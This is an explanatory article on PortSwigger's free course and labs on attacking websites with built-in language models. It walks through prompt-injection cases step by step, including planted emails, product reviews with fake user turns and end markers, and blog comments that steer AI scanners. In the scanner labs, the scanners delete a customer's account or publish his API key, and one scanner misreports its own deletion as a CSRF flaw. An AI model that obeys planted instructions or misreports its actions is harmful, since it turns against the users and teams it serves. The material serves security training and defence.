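# PortSwigger's free course and labs on web LLM attacks

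## What the course is and what it teaches

"Web LLM attacks" is a free online course about attacking and defending websites with a built-in large language model (LLM). An LLM is a program trained on text that answers written requests by predicting words. On a website, it usually chats with customers, but it may also translate pages or sort comments by tone. The course is part of the Web Security Academy, the training site of PortSwigger, a British company that makes Burp Suite. Security testers use Burp Suite to intercept and alter traffic between a browser and a website and see how the site responds.

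PortSwigger offers the Academy for free and aims it particularly at penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their own systems, and bug bounty hunters, outsiders who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Its writers include academics, the company's researchers and Dafydd Stuttard, who wrote *The Web Application Hacker's Handbook*. James Kettle of PortSwigger designed many of the topics and exercises, according to SC Media's *Top 10 Web Hacking Techniques of 2025 and a Hint for 2026*.

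Most topics combine written explanation with labs. A lab is a deliberately vulnerable website that starts on demand and marks itself solved once the learner reaches a set goal, such as deleting another user's account. Learners can track their progress with an account, and the first to solve a new lab win merchandise and a place in a Hall of Fame. Some labs need a tool, and PortSwigger sells one, Burp Suite, which also has a free edition. The company also charges for the Burp Suite Certified Practitioner exam. The Academy prepares people for this exam, according to allthewriteups, a collection of published solutions.

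PortSwigger's LLM course is undated, and no launch announcement has been found (the company says it announces new labs on Twitter). The earliest firm date is 18 January 2024, when the Chinese security site CTFIOT reposted the full text as *Web LLM attacks*. An undated issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, *Cloud Threat Landscape, Web LLM Security Labs, Azure Logs Primer*, seems to come from the same month and mentions hands-on labs, so at least some of the exercises were probably online by then too. The course may be weeks or months older than the repost. CTFIOT's copy matches the text that PortSwigger still had online in September 2025, so learners are reading an account of the field as it stood in early 2024.

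### How a website connects a model to its functions

An LLM can only produce text, so before a shop's chat assistant can look up an order or reset a password, the shop's programmers have to connect the model to the site's operations, known as APIs or functions. Along with the customer's message, the site sends the model a list of functions, describing what each one does and which arguments it takes, such as an email address or order number. When a message seems to call for one of them, the model returns structured text containing the function's name and arguments. The site's program reads that text, runs the function and sends the result back to the model, which then writes the reply the customer sees.

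PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, the course's teaching text, breaks the process into seven steps, and the first five agree with this account. The client (the program that talks to the model) sends the model the user's prompt. The model returns the function's arguments as an object in JSON, a common format for structured data. The client calls the function, processes the response and appends it to the conversation. In step six, "the LLM calls the external API with the function response", and in step seven the LLM summarises the result for the user.

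Step six is unclear about who makes the call. A model cannot open a network connection, so some program has to send the request based on what the model wrote. PortSwigger may have had a particular arrangement in mind, since it offers the sequence as an example for LLMs that need a separate function to build a valid request first, and a company that hosts a model may also run calls on its own servers. Even then, ordinary software around the model makes the call. A few lines later, PortSwigger accurately writes that the LLM is "effectively" calling APIs on the user's behalf.

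The slip matters because it hides the best place for a defence, which is the code that runs after the model produces its text and before the function runs. That code can check who the user is and whether they are allowed to take the action, and it can ask them to confirm first. PortSwigger recommends this confirmation step because users may not know that their assistant is calling functions.

### The web flaws behind the exercises

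Much of the course consists of old attacks by a new route, and it takes some knowledge of the old ones for granted. These come up in the text or the labs:

- SQL injection: an attacker slips database commands into input that a site pastes into a query written in SQL, the language most databases use.
- Operating-system command injection: an attacker slips extra commands into input that a site passes to the command line of its server.
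- Path traversal: an attacker supplies a file name that leads out of the folder the site meant to expose.
- Cross-site scripting (XSS): a flaw lets an attacker's code run in another user's browser as if it belonged to the site.
- Cross-site request forgery (CSRF): an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request the user did not intend.
- Server-side request forgery (SSRF): an attacker makes a server send requests to systems that the attacker cannot reach directly.

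Two further terms are specific to LLMs. Excessive agency is a design in which an LLM can reach functions or data that someone can get it to use harmfully. Insecure output handling means passing an LLM's output to a browser or another system without checking or cleaning it. If a site inserts the model's reply into a page unchecked, any script in the reply runs in the reader's browser, which is XSS. *From prompt to pwned*, by the French security company Quarkslab, defines insecure output handling in nearly the same way and adds that it can even let an attacker run code on the server.

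PortSwigger compares an attack on an LLM integration to server-side request forgery (SSRF). In a typical SSRF attack, a website offers to fetch something, such as a picture, from an address the user supplies, and the attacker supplies the address of an internal system. That system would reject a request from the attacker, but it accepts this one because it comes from the site's own server. Similarly, an attacker who cannot call a shop's account functions from outside can write to its chat assistant instead. The model returns a function call, the site's program runs it, and the function accepts the call because it trusts the program. Testers can apply this comparison by checking whose authority a call carries when it reaches the function.

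The comparison fits less well elsewhere. Nobody can draw up a list of permitted sentences to check input against, as a site can with addresses. Several of the attacks in the course also need a victim, a second user whose assistant reads what the attacker has planted. These look more like CSRF, since the harmful request goes out under the victim's own login. PortSwigger says only that the two are "often similar" at a high level, and the comparison works well as an introduction for someone who already knows web security.

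### Finding the flaws

PortSwigger's method has three steps: identify the model's inputs, work out what data and APIs it can reach, then probe those for vulnerabilities.

Inputs include everything the model reads. The chat box is the direct input. PortSwigger's example of an indirect input is training data, although an outsider can far more easily put text in web pages, emails and product reviews.

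For the second step, the course suggests asking the model which APIs it can use, then asking for details of the interesting ones. If it refuses, the tester can supply misleading context, for example by claiming to be its developer. This can work because the model receives only text and cannot itself verify who typed it. Its answer is also generated text and may omit a function or invent one, so a tester should treat it as a lead and confirm it by producing an effect on the site. PortSwigger warns on its lab pages that the exercises use a live LLM whose responses are unpredictable, and that learners may have to rephrase their prompts.

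In the third step, the tester sends classic web exploits to every API on the resulting map, including those that look harmless. A function that takes a file name may be open to path traversal, whatever its purpose. The step is complete only when an exploit has had a real effect. The security firm 7ASecurity sets the same standard for professional tests in its *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), where testing means following a planted instruction until it actually exposes data.

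### Prompt injection and the forwarded email

Many of these attacks begin with prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that makes an LLM act outside its intended purpose. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text to the model and indirect when the attacker plants it in content the model reads later. The training company SecureFlag (2024) treats "jailbreaking" as a synonym for prompt injection, while PortSwigger uses "jailbreaker prompts" more narrowly, for prompts that get round restrictions in the model's instructions.

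The course explains indirect prompt injection with an example in which a user called Carlos asks his assistant to summarise his latest email. The model returns a call to the function that fetches the email. The email contains a friendly greeting, followed by a request to forward all of Carlos's mail to someone called Peter. The model then returns a call to the function that creates forwarding rules, with Peter as the argument, and Peter receives Carlos's mail from then on.

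Carlos made an ordinary request, and Peter never used the assistant. The attack works because the model receives Carlos's request and the body of the email as one stretch of text, so a sentence in the email can look just like something Carlos might have asked for. It also requires the site to have given a mail-reading tool the power to forward mail elsewhere. If the assistant had needed to ask Carlos before using that function, he would have had a chance to stop the attack.

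PortSwigger then says that an LLM can "understand", "when integrated correctly", that it should ignore instructions inside a web page or an email. The quotation marks around "understand" are PortSwigger's own, and the company next describes two ways around this protection. An attacker can add fake markup to the planted text so that it looks like a system message, or include a made-up reply from the user so that the attacker's request looks like the user's next turn in the conversation.

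Developers can train a model to give less weight to fetched content, and a site can label such content as untrusted. Both measures make the attack fail more often, but neither guarantees that it will fail, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* describes a contest in which teams built defences to stop a model from leaking a secret string in its instructions, then attacked one another's defences. Every defence failed at least once. The contest tested direct attacks on models that are now old, so its results are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would follow instructions in a planted email.

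More recent evidence comes from products. In January 2026, Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described a case similar to the one in the course. When a user of the mail assistant Superhuman AI asked for a summary of recent mail, an attacker's email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages, some financial or medical, to the attacker's Google Form. The assistant sent the text inside an image address on a Google domain. The page's security rules allowed images from that domain, and a form hosted there stores whatever data the address contains. Superhuman fixed the flaw. Microsoft had earlier fixed its 365 Copilot after the research group Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak attack, which Willison called an extended variant of something already seen in a dozen products. Willison also relayed a finding by Brave, a browser maker, that indirect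 injection is a "systemic challenge" for AI browsers. None of these cases provides a failure rate, but they involve commercial products from companies with every reason to integrate their models correctly.

OpenAI's design choices also support this view. Its Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. According to the description Willison quotes, it does not keep injections out of the content ChatGPT processes, so they can still distort an answer. Willison argues that theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, and that removing the last usually reduces usefulness the least. In Carlos's case, the forwarding rule is the way to send data out. Willison also recommends a paper on design patterns for securing LLM agents, by eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. PortSwigger's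 sentence would be safe if it were limited to the claim that a well-integrated model ignores planted instructions more often than a badly integrated one. PortSwigger's defence advice, which puts access control in the application, does not depend on the stronger claim.

### The learning path and the training data

PortSwigger also offers the same material as a guided learning path, *Web LLM attacks*. As of May 2026, the path is at Practitioner level, the middle of the Academy's three, and has 17 steps in five parts. Three steps introduce LLMs, six cover APIs, functions and plugins, four cover indirect prompt injection, one covers leaks of training data, and three cover defence.

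The course gives training data much less space and covers it less well. To extract it, PortSwigger suggests giving the model the start of a phrase, such as the first part of an error message or a known username, and letting it complete the rest. This can work because the opening of a sequence that occurred in training can make the rest of it a likely output. But a model will also complete phrases that weren't in its training data, and the course doesn't warn that a plausible set of personal details proves nothing until someone checks it against real records.

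Training data poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns. PortSwigger calls it "a type of indirect prompt injection", but the two are better treated separately. Both deliver the attacker's text through some channel other than the chat box, but they differ in nearly every other way that matters to a defender. An injected instruction acts when the model reads it and leaves the model unchanged, whereas poisoned data alters the model during training, so the effect can reach every user and may last until someone retrains or replaces the model. The data need not contain an instruction at all, since a thousand false statements about a product would be enough. PortSwigger's own description supports this. It gives the result as wrong or misleading information, and the causes as untrusted sources and an overly broad dataset. Limiting the functions an assistant can call would have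 protected Carlos, but it would not correct a model that had learned falsehoods.

### Coverage beside the OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, distinguishes them in its Top 10 for LLM Applications. Teaching notes at Loyola Marymount University call this list "pretty authoritative", and many training companies organise their lessons around it. The course uses terms from the first edition, published in 2023, whose headings include insecure output handling, training data poisoning and excessive agency. The revised list, which OWASP labelled the 2025 edition, came out in November 2024, according to SC Media's *Looking Back on 2024*.

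| 2023 list | 2025 list | Original course and its four chat labs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Prompt injection | 1 Prompt injection | Text and lab |
| 2 Insecure output handling | 5 Improper output handling | Text and lab |
| 3 Training data poisoning | 4 Data and model poisoning | Text only |
| 4 Model denial of service | 10 Unbounded consumption | Nothing |
| 5 Supply chain vulnerabilities | 3 Supply chain | A line of advice |
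| 6 Sensitive information disclosure | 2 Sensitive information disclosure | Text only, mainly on training data |
| 7 Insecure plugin design | No entry of its own | Text and lab |
| 8 Excessive agency | 6 Excessive agency | Text and lab |
| 9 Overreliance | 9 Misinformation | Nothing on relying too much on answers |
| 10 Model theft | No entry of its own | Nothing |
| No entry | 7 System prompt leakage | A passing mention |
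| No entry | 8 Vector and embedding weaknesses | Nothing |

The last row concerns systems that search a store of documents by numerical similarity and pass the results to the model. Because the risks were renumbered, a risk's number can mislead without the list's year. *Portswigger Lab*, by the learner chiomaibeakanma, ranks excessive agency eighth, as the 2023 list did. *NEW Security Labs Focus on OWASP Top 10 for LLM*, by SamHouston, announces a lesson from the security company Veracode in which the eighth risk is vectors.

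It is unclear whether the OWASP LLM Top 10 has a 2026 edition. AI Security Consortium's *Announcing AI Goat v2.0* (2026), a post of 10 October about a rival set of labs, carries the keyword "OWASP LLM Top 10 2026". But the site menu on the page for OWASP Gen AI Security Project's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026), which OWASP updated on 27 October, lists only the 2025 and 2023/24 editions. The menu is better evidence because it is OWASP's own, and the keyword may only be there for search engines.

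The four chat labs all concern what happens when a finished model is connected to a website. *Walkthrough*, by yashfren, lists them as excessive agency, vulnerable APIs, indirect prompt injection and insecure output handling. The course covers poisoning and leaked training data in text but has no labs on them, probably because PortSwigger would have to train a model on corrupted or secret data, whereas a vulnerable shop is easy to start and reset. The omission of cost is more surprising, because a website's owner can test for it without touching the model. 7ASecurity includes a check that rate limits actually cap spending, but the course has neither text nor a lab on this. PortSwigger has covered disclosure of secrets better since it added its AI-powered scanner topic. In one of those later labs, the learner has to obtain another user's API key by planting text for an LLM to read, rather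 than by extracting the key from training data.

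## The four chat assistant labs, step by step

All four labs are set in a fictional online shop with a support assistant called Arti Ficial. The learner has to delete the account of a user called Carlos in three of the labs and a file from his home directory in the other. *Web Security Academy*, by Luke, a master's student in Taiwan, lists the first lab as Apprentice level, the next two as Practitioner and the last as Expert. Luke solved them between 3 and 8 January 2026.

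The labs also show learners a log of the traffic between the site and the model, including each function call and its arguments. It is worth reading because the assistant's replies are often unreliable accounts of what happened.

### Lab 1: excessive agency

The first assistant can reset passwords, look up products and run a function called Debug SQL, which takes an entire SQL statement and runs it on the shop's database. In PortSwigger's official solution, the learner asks the assistant which functions exist and what Debug SQL accepts, then has it read the users table, which includes a password column, and delete Carlos from that table. This isn't SQL injection, because Debug SQL is meant to take SQL commands.

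Learners can solve the lab with even less. In *exploiting llm apis with excessive agency*, the learner just asked the assistant to delete Carlos, and the log shows that the model wrote the SQL itself.

The assistant told Luke it would have to verify his identity before deleting an account, and asked for a username or email address. Luke didn't know Carlos's email address, so he asked the assistant for it. The assistant told him, then deleted the account when he gave the address back. Other learners didn't run into this check, so the shop's programmers probably never wrote it. The model seems to have made it up by producing the sort of question a support agent would ask.

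The flaw is that the shop connected a debugging tool to a public chat. *four ways llm apps turn data into actions* (2026), a June analysis of all four labs, recommends removing the tool and offering narrow functions instead, such as one that looks up a product by its number. An attacker who talks the model into misusing that function gets only a product description.

### Lab 2: vulnerabilities in LLM APIs

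In the second lab, the learner has to delete a file called morale.txt from the server. The assistant can reset passwords, sign people up for a newsletter and look up products, none of which appears to involve files.

PortSwigger reasons that deleting the file will probably require remote code execution, which means getting the server to run the attacker's commands. Its solution starts with the newsletter because functions that send email sometimes use an operating-system command, which could leave them open to command injection. The password reset presumably sends email too, but the learner has no account to test it with.

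The learner first subscribes an address at a domain the lab provides. A confirmation email arrives, which shows that the call works. Next, the learner replaces the part before the @ sign with a shell expression that outputs the current user's name. Before running a command, a shell replaces such an expression with its output, so the next email is addressed to "carlos" at the same domain. The learner can read it because the lab's inbox displays mail for every address at that domain, as *Burp Web Academy Web LLM Attacks* (2025), a Chinese walkthrough, notes.

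That email confirms that the server runs commands as Carlos, who can delete files in his own home directory. The learner then repeats the request with a deletion command in the address.

The assistant may answer this last request with an error, which PortSwigger tells learners to expect. A successful deletion prints nothing, so the email probably fails because its address has nothing before the @ sign, but by then the file is already deleted. Luke recorded the lab as complete even though the assistant had called his address invalid.

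The lasting fix is to send mail through a library, or to pass the address to the mail program as a single argument without using a shell. Checking the address format is weaker, because email addresses can legally contain some characters that have a special meaning in a shell. A reviewer who looked only at the function names would miss this vulnerability. *four ways llm apps turn data into actions* suggests asking which interpreter will eventually read each argument.

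### Lab 3: indirect prompt injection

From this lab on, the attacker needs a victim who uses the assistant. Carlos often asks it about a leather jacket, and the learner has to get his account deleted when he asks.

This assistant can look up products, reset passwords, change an account's email address and delete an account. A learner who asks for a deletion without logging in gets an error. After registering, the learner asks to change their email address, and the assistant does so without needing to be told whose account to change. PortSwigger infers that the deletion function also acts on the account of whoever is logged in. To delete Carlos's account, an attacker therefore needs the call to come from Carlos's own session.

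The attack uses the product lookup, which returns customer reviews along with the price and description. In the official solution, the learner first reviews a different product, an umbrella, writing that it is out of stock and signing as an administrator. When the learner then asks about the umbrella, the assistant says it is out of stock, which shows that text in a review can change its answers.

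The learner then replaces the review with one that contains some praise, a run of closing quotation marks and brackets, a line marking the end of the review, and a fake message in which the user asks to have their account deleted. When the learner asks about the umbrella again, the assistant deletes the learner's own account. The learner then registers a new account, posts the same review under the jacket and waits for Carlos to ask about it.

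Testing the attack on the umbrella keeps Carlos from encountering it until it is ready. yashfren tested on the jacket instead, and the lab was solved at almost the same moment the test account disappeared.

A March 2025 log published by allthewriteups shows what the model receives. The site sends it the product record as JSON, in a separate entry labelled as a tool's output, with each review in its own field. The attack worked despite that label. The write-up compares the brackets to SQL injection, where the attacker's text has to fit the syntax around it. The comparison is imperfect because a stray quotation mark ends the field in SQL injection, while here the site's software escapes quotation marks and so keeps the record intact. The brackets in the official solution don't match the record's structure, but they only have to look to the model like the end of a record.

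Some imitation of that kind seems to help. In *four ways llm apps turn data into actions*, a review that only claimed to be from Carlos failed, and so did one with simpler markers. When the full version worked, the assistant's visible answer contained only the praise, so a real customer would have seen nothing wrong, but the account was gone immediately afterwards.

As with the forwarded email, a confirmation step would have let Carlos stop the attack. The request would have to come from the site's own code, outside the chat, because the model could mistake a planted sentence for his answer. Luke's review told the assistant to skip any further confirmation. Removing the deletion function alone might not have saved the account, because Luke also sketched a second route, which he didn't need, where the assistant would change Carlos's email address to the attacker's so that the attacker could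 reset the password and log in.

### Lab 4: insecure output handling

The last lab has the same victim and jacket, but its assistant can only reset passwords and look up products. The flaw is in the chat window, which inserts messages into the page as HTML, so the browser interprets any tags in them.

The learner first sends the assistant an image tag with a script attached that runs when the image fails to load. An alert box appears, which PortSwigger takes as a sign that the chat window is vulnerable to XSS. The window is vulnerable, but *PS*, a walkthrough with logs from July 2025, points out that it was only displaying the learner's own message. To harm Carlos, the tag has to come back in the model's reply. *Burp Web Academy Web LLM Attacks* shows that tags can come back this way, with page code in which a script tag from a review appears unencoded in the assistant's answer. That script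 didn't run, probably because browsers ignore script tags that a page inserts after loading, but scripts attached to images and frames do run.

The review is dangerous in the chat, but the shop's product page displays it safely because it encodes the angle brackets. Encoding replaces them with codes that the browser displays as characters and doesn't treat as markup.

The planted review contains a frame, a small page within the page, that loads the reader's account settings. When the assistant repeats the review to Carlos, the attack runs like this:

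1. Carlos's browser builds the frame and requests his account page, attaching his login cookie as it would for any page on the site.
2. The script waits for the page to load. Because the chat and the account page belong to the same site, the browser lets the script reach inside the frame.
3. The script submits the second form on the page, which is the one for deleting the account.

That form contains a CSRF token, a random value the site puts in its own forms so it can reject forged ones. *Burp Web Academy Web LLM Attacks* describes how a learner expected the token to block a direct deletion and tried to get Carlos's cookie instead, but the script couldn't read it. The frame gets round both obstacles because the browser supplies the cookie and the script submits the genuine form, which already contains a valid token.

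In this lab, Carlos's browser deletes his account. The assistant has no function for deleting accounts, and in the log in *PS* the model only calls the product lookup and writes its reply. PortSwigger's solution wrongly ends by saying that "the injected prompt causes the LLM to delete his account", which is true of lab 3.

*four ways llm apps turn data into actions* suggests raising an alarm when an account deletion follows a product lookup, which is an odd sequence for a shop assistant. That alarm would catch lab 3 but miss lab 4, where the function log shows only an ordinary lookup and the deletion reaches the server as a form submitted from Carlos's browser.

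In the official solution, the model's response includes a warning about the image tag in a review. When a review contains only the iframe, the model returns an error and the account is not deleted. The learner then puts the same iframe in a sentence about a free T-shirt with the code printed on it, and the model repeats the iframe in its response.

Learners have proposed contradictory rules for what the model lets through. *PS* concludes that it filters out image tags but not frames, though its test changed the surrounding sentence as well as the tag. *Burp Web Academy Web LLM Attacks* gets an image tag through by mixing capital and small letters, and concludes that the frame needs double quotation marks around it, but *four ways llm apps turn data into actions* reports success without them. A shop that already encodes the same text correctly on its review page has no reason to rely on such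 an erratic filter.

### The defences, and the missing one

| Lab | Entry point | Flaw | Who or what carries out the harmful act | Control that would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Excessive agency | Attacker's chat message | A function accepts any database command | The database function, called by the model | Narrow functions in place of Debug SQL |
| 2 Vulnerabilities in LLM APIs | Email address in a chat message | The newsletter function passes the address to a shell | The server's shell | Sending mail without a shell |
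| 3 Indirect prompt injection | Product review | Text in a review can trigger account functions | The deletion function, called by the model in Carlos's session | Confirmation by Carlos outside the chat |
| 4 Insecure output handling | Product review | The chat window treats replies as live HTML | Carlos's browser | Encoding replies before display |

The first of PortSwigger's three rules for defence is to treat every API the model can reach as publicly accessible, which means requiring authentication for calls and enforcing access control in the application rather than relying on the model for it. This rule applies directly to lab 1, since nobody would knowingly publish a function that runs any database command. In lab 2, requiring a login would reduce the number of possible attackers, but any customer could still inject a command.

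Lab 3 already requires a login, but this doesn't protect Carlos, because he is logged in. The rule only protects him if the site gives the assistant less power than Carlos has. PortSwigger says proper privilege control can mitigate indirect injection "to some extent", which seems about right.

The second rule is to keep sensitive data from the model and give it only what the least privileged user may see. Lab 1 also breaks this rule, because an anonymous visitor can read the table of users. The other three labs don't depend on a leak, and even in lab 1 the attacker can delete the user Carlos without reading any data.

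PortSwigger's third rule is not to rely on prompts to block attacks. One of its examples of a weak instruction is "ignore requests containing a payload". The model in lab 4 already did something like this, but a payload placed in a sentence about a T-shirt got past it.

A developer could follow all three rules and still lose Carlos's account in lab 4, because the attack uses no privileged function or secret data and the site isn't relying on a prompt to stop it. The missing rule is to encode the model's output before displaying it. PortSwigger's definition of insecure output handling implies this rule, but its defence section doesn't list it. The rule does appear in PortSwigger's *All learning materials*, where "Encode data on output" is the first heading under preventing XSS. Guidance on an Isle of Man government site, *artificial intelligence insecure output handling*, counts customer chatbots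 among the systems at risk, especially where a site renders their output as HTML.

A shop that wants bold type or links in its replies can allow a short list of safe formatting. Asking for the password again before deleting an account would also have stopped this attack. It would have stopped the one in lab 3 too, if the deletion function had the same requirement.

### What the live model does to the exercise

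The live-LLM warning appears on all four lab pages. PortSwigger also says there that it has tested the solutions extensively, but learners may still need to change the steps slightly. The scanner labs have a shorter version, in which PortSwigger also suggests repeating the scan. Chat systems usually pick each word partly at random, so the same message can lead to a different answer or function call.

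Learners' accounts support this. *Exploiting vulnerabilities in LLM APIs* (siunam, May 2024) describes how the assistant in lab 2 refused to list its functions until siunam posed as the site's developer. In the official solution, this step works without any such pretence. yashfren had to send the same deletion command several times in that lab and never found out why. *AI Plugin Injection* reports a similar problem on another training platform, Immersive Labs, where UV needed 15 attempts to get a prompt to work.

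Other failures may not have come from the model's wording. In March 2024, a learner reported a bug on PortSwigger's forum: lab 3 still showed as unsolved after the user had been deleted. That September, Romeo (2024) wrote in *Exploiting insecure output handling in LLMs not solving* that the suggested solution to lab 4 deleted Romeo's own account, but that Carlos never seemed to ask about the jacket. A PortSwigger employee replied the next day that the solution had just worked for him, and asked for details. Romeo's attack text evidently worked, so the fault may have been in the simulated customer, or the model may have answered Carlos differently.

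Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports. The forum closed on 1 November 2024, according to a notice above *Labs keep crashing* (JPwnage, 2024), and later accounts come mostly from blogs, where people tend to write about labs they have solved.

Because the results are unpredictable, a tester working on a real system should repeat each attack and record how often it works. Suppose an attack works one time in ten and each attempt is independent. A tester who stops after ten attempts will miss it about 35% of the time, while an attacker who makes twenty attempts has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. In labs 3 and 4, the attacker doesn't have to repeat anything, since every customer who asks about the jacket sets off another attempt.

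This realism has drawbacks in an exercise, though. A beginner whose attempt fails can't easily tell whether the idea was wrong or the attempt was unlucky, and the quickest way out is to paste in the official text. *Burp Web Academy Web LLM Attacks*, a learner's account, describes lab 3 as impossible without knowing the template for the planted review. Two students who do the same thing may also get different results, so the "solved" mark is a doubtful basis for a grade. A teacher could ask for the log as well. If it shows the right function receiving the right kind of argument, the student has understood the attack, even if Carlos's account wasn't deleted.

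## The AI-powered scanner labs added by 2026

PortSwigger later added a topic on AI-powered scanners, which test websites for security flaws using an LLM that reads the site's pages and chooses what to test next. The teaching text, *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities*, and four labs were online by April 2026. The LLM course's main page didn't mention the topic in September 2025, so it was probably added between those dates. No release announcement or later labs were found, though either may exist.

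The learner can't chat with the scanner and can influence it only through what it reads. In the first two labs, the learner logs in to an ordinary account, comments on a blog post and clicks "Scan site". The scanner then reads the comments while logged in as Carlos, whose credentials it has so that it can test the pages behind the login. A real attacker would leave the comment and wait for the next scan.

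### Why a comment can steer a scanner

A rule-based scanner crawls a site, sends prepared inputs and checks the responses for known signs of a flaw, such as a database error. A comment asking someone to delete an account has no effect on this kind of scanner because it matches none of those signs. But the scanner also misses flaws that don't produce a known sign, such as a checkout that accepts the same voucher twice. An LLM can find some of these flaws because it can use the meaning of a page to plan its next request.

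That ability also lets a stranger's comment affect the plan. If the model treats a sentence in the comment as an instruction, it returns a matching tool call, and the scanner's program runs it with Carlos's login.

PortSwigger compares this to CSRF because in both cases the attacker gets a more privileged actor to do something the attacker can't do directly. That actor is a user's browser in CSRF and the scanner here. Sites commonly block CSRF with a token in their forms, so the comparison could lead a developer to the wrong defence. A scanner can load the genuine form and submit it with the token included, as Carlos's browser did in the last chat lab.

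In a CSRF attack, the attacker also usually cannot see the site's response. A scanner can read a response and copy it elsewhere, so an attacker can use it to steal data as well as cause damage.

### The four labs by mechanism

In the first lab, the learner has to delete Carlos's account. The scanner can already do this because it is logged in as him, so the comment only has to give the model a reason to do it. One learner, who published a write-up of all four labs in June 2026, found that the scanner deleted the account and then reported the deletion as a CSRF flaw. A security team relying on that report would look for the fault in the wrong place.

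In the second lab, the learner must obtain Carlos's API key, a secret string that lets a program use his account. Learners can see their own key on their account page, so the scanner can presumably read his in the same place. In PortSwigger's solution, the planted comment gets the scanner to post the key as a new comment on the blog, and the learner copies it from there. Only Carlos's actual key solves the lab.

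The third lab uses the scanner's position inside the site's network. The goal is again to delete Carlos, but PortSwigger says learners need to know about routing-based SSRF. This attack relies on the Host header, the part of a web request that names the site it is for. Many organisations put a front server before their internal machines, and it uses the header to decide which machine gets each request. If the front server accepts any value, an attacker can name an internal machine in the header and have the request forwarded there.

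The request goes to the site's usual address and the false header diverts it, whereas in ordinary SSRF the attacker supplies the address to fetch. According to the June account, the lab's front server rejects false headers from outside, so the learner needs the scanner to send the request from inside. That learner first spent a long time on the site's stock checker, which fetches addresses supplied by users, but the internal service refused the checker's requests because they didn't appear to come from the service's own machine.

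PortSwigger describes the attack as a chain of prompt injection, control of the Host header and the scanner's privileged network position. A company could stop the attack at the front server without changing the model.

The fourth lab again involves Carlos's API key, but this scanner has added defences against planted instructions. The June learner still obtained the key. A model refuses requests it classifies as harmful, but it can misclassify them, so refusal doesn't reliably protect a secret that the scanner can both read and publish.

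### How far the wording matters

PortSwigger teaches that a bare command is less likely to work than one that looks authoritative or legitimate, and suggests adding urgency. The June learner agrees about bare commands but found that fake system messages also failed, and that the scanner reported them as attempted attacks. Ordinary-sounding requests worked. The learner concludes that more aggressive injections are less likely to succeed.

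PortSwigger's solution to the second lab doesn't fit that rule, since its comment opens with an alarm in capital letters. The June account covers one person's trials on an unnamed model and gives too few counts to compare the success rates of different wordings. Earlier attempts may also have affected later ones, because PortSwigger warns that conflicting injections on the same page can confuse the model. The account is still good evidence that a calm request can get through, but much weaker evidence that calm requests generally work better. A filter that looks for shouting and fake system messages will therefore miss some attacks.

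### The four design principles

PortSwigger bases its defence advice on the assumption that an attacker can influence the model's plan. It recommends giving the scanner only the permissions it needs for the current test, keeping its identity separate from an administrator's, enforcing access controls on the server, and treating all content that users can change as untrusted. The principles affect the labs differently:

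| Principle | Lab 1: deleting the account | Labs 2 and 4: disclosing the key | Lab 3: reaching the internal service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Stops it if the scanner's login can't delete accounts | Stops it if the login can't read keys | Stops it only if the limits also cover network access |
| Separate identities | A dedicated test account puts only itself at risk | Only the test account's key can leak | Little effect, because the attack relies on network position |
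| Server-side controls | Stop it if deletion needs approval outside the scanner's reach | Stop it if the site never displays a full key again after issuing it | Stop it if the front server rejects unknown hosts |
| User content is untrusted | Limits it, if the design acts on the assumption | Limits it in the same way | Limits it in the same way |

A dedicated test account would protect Carlos in three of the four labs, and most companies could create one easily. But PortSwigger's second principle is mainly about separating the scanner's permissions from those of real administrators. Carlos appears to be an ordinary user, so a company could keep its scanner away from administrator accounts and still expose his account. The company also needs to keep the scanner out of real customers' accounts.

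A server-side password check before deletion would have protected Carlos in the last two chat labs, but it wouldn't here because the scanner has his password. The server would have to require approval through something the scanner can't use, such as a code sent to his phone.

The fourth principle, treating comments as untrusted, is harder to apply directly. The scanner has to read comments to test the site, and no routine cleaning step can remove every instruction from ordinary language. The principle mainly gives a company a reason to apply the other three.

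The June account recommends some controls that PortSwigger's list leaves out or only implies. One is a filter that blocks anything resembling a secret before it leaves the scanner, whatever justification the model gives. The learner also recommends a list of permitted destinations for the scanner's requests and human approval for irreversible actions. For security teams watching the logs, the account suggests four main warning signs:

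- The scanner's account changes or deletes something.
- The scanner reads a sensitive page and soon afterwards writes to a place outsiders can read.
- The scanner sends a request with an internal address in the Host header.
- The scanner's output contains text that looks like a secret.

The first sign works for a scanner that only audits content, as the learner assumes, but many web scanners routinely submit forms and would set off the alarm constantly. The second sign is more specific because it depends on the order of events. However, if the alarm sounds after the scanner has posted the key, it is too late to keep the key secret, though the site can still cancel it.

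### Evidence from a real security agent

The labs are based on the possibility that an AI security tool will obey text from the site it is testing. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested this on CAI, a framework for AI agents that look for and exploit security flaws. They set up a web server whose pages contained planted instructions, then told the agent to examine it. They tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each.

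The attacks succeeded in 128 of 140 attempts, or 91.4%. Direct instructions to run a command worked in all 20 attempts, while instructions hidden in code comments or documentation worked in 7 of 10. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of "100%", which appears to mean that every variant worked at least once. In the paper's detailed example, the researchers intercepted the final command before it could give the attacker control of the tester's machine.

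One variant closely resembles the second lab. The agent sent the attacker's server its environment variables (settings stored on the machine it runs on), including an API key. The attacker didn't need a public comment section because the agent was already communicating with that server.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then added four layers of defence:

- The agent's commands run in an isolated container.
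- A tool checks web content for known injection patterns and labels it as data.
- Another check stops the agent from writing scripts that decode and run hidden commands.
- Further checks, some using AI, examine the agent's input and output.

With these defences in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded, and the average added delay was 12.3 milliseconds. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. That figure applies only to these 14 attacks, which the researchers already knew about. They don't report testing the defences against a new attacker who had studied them and tried to get round them. They call the defences fragile and warn that new model capabilities could open ways past them.

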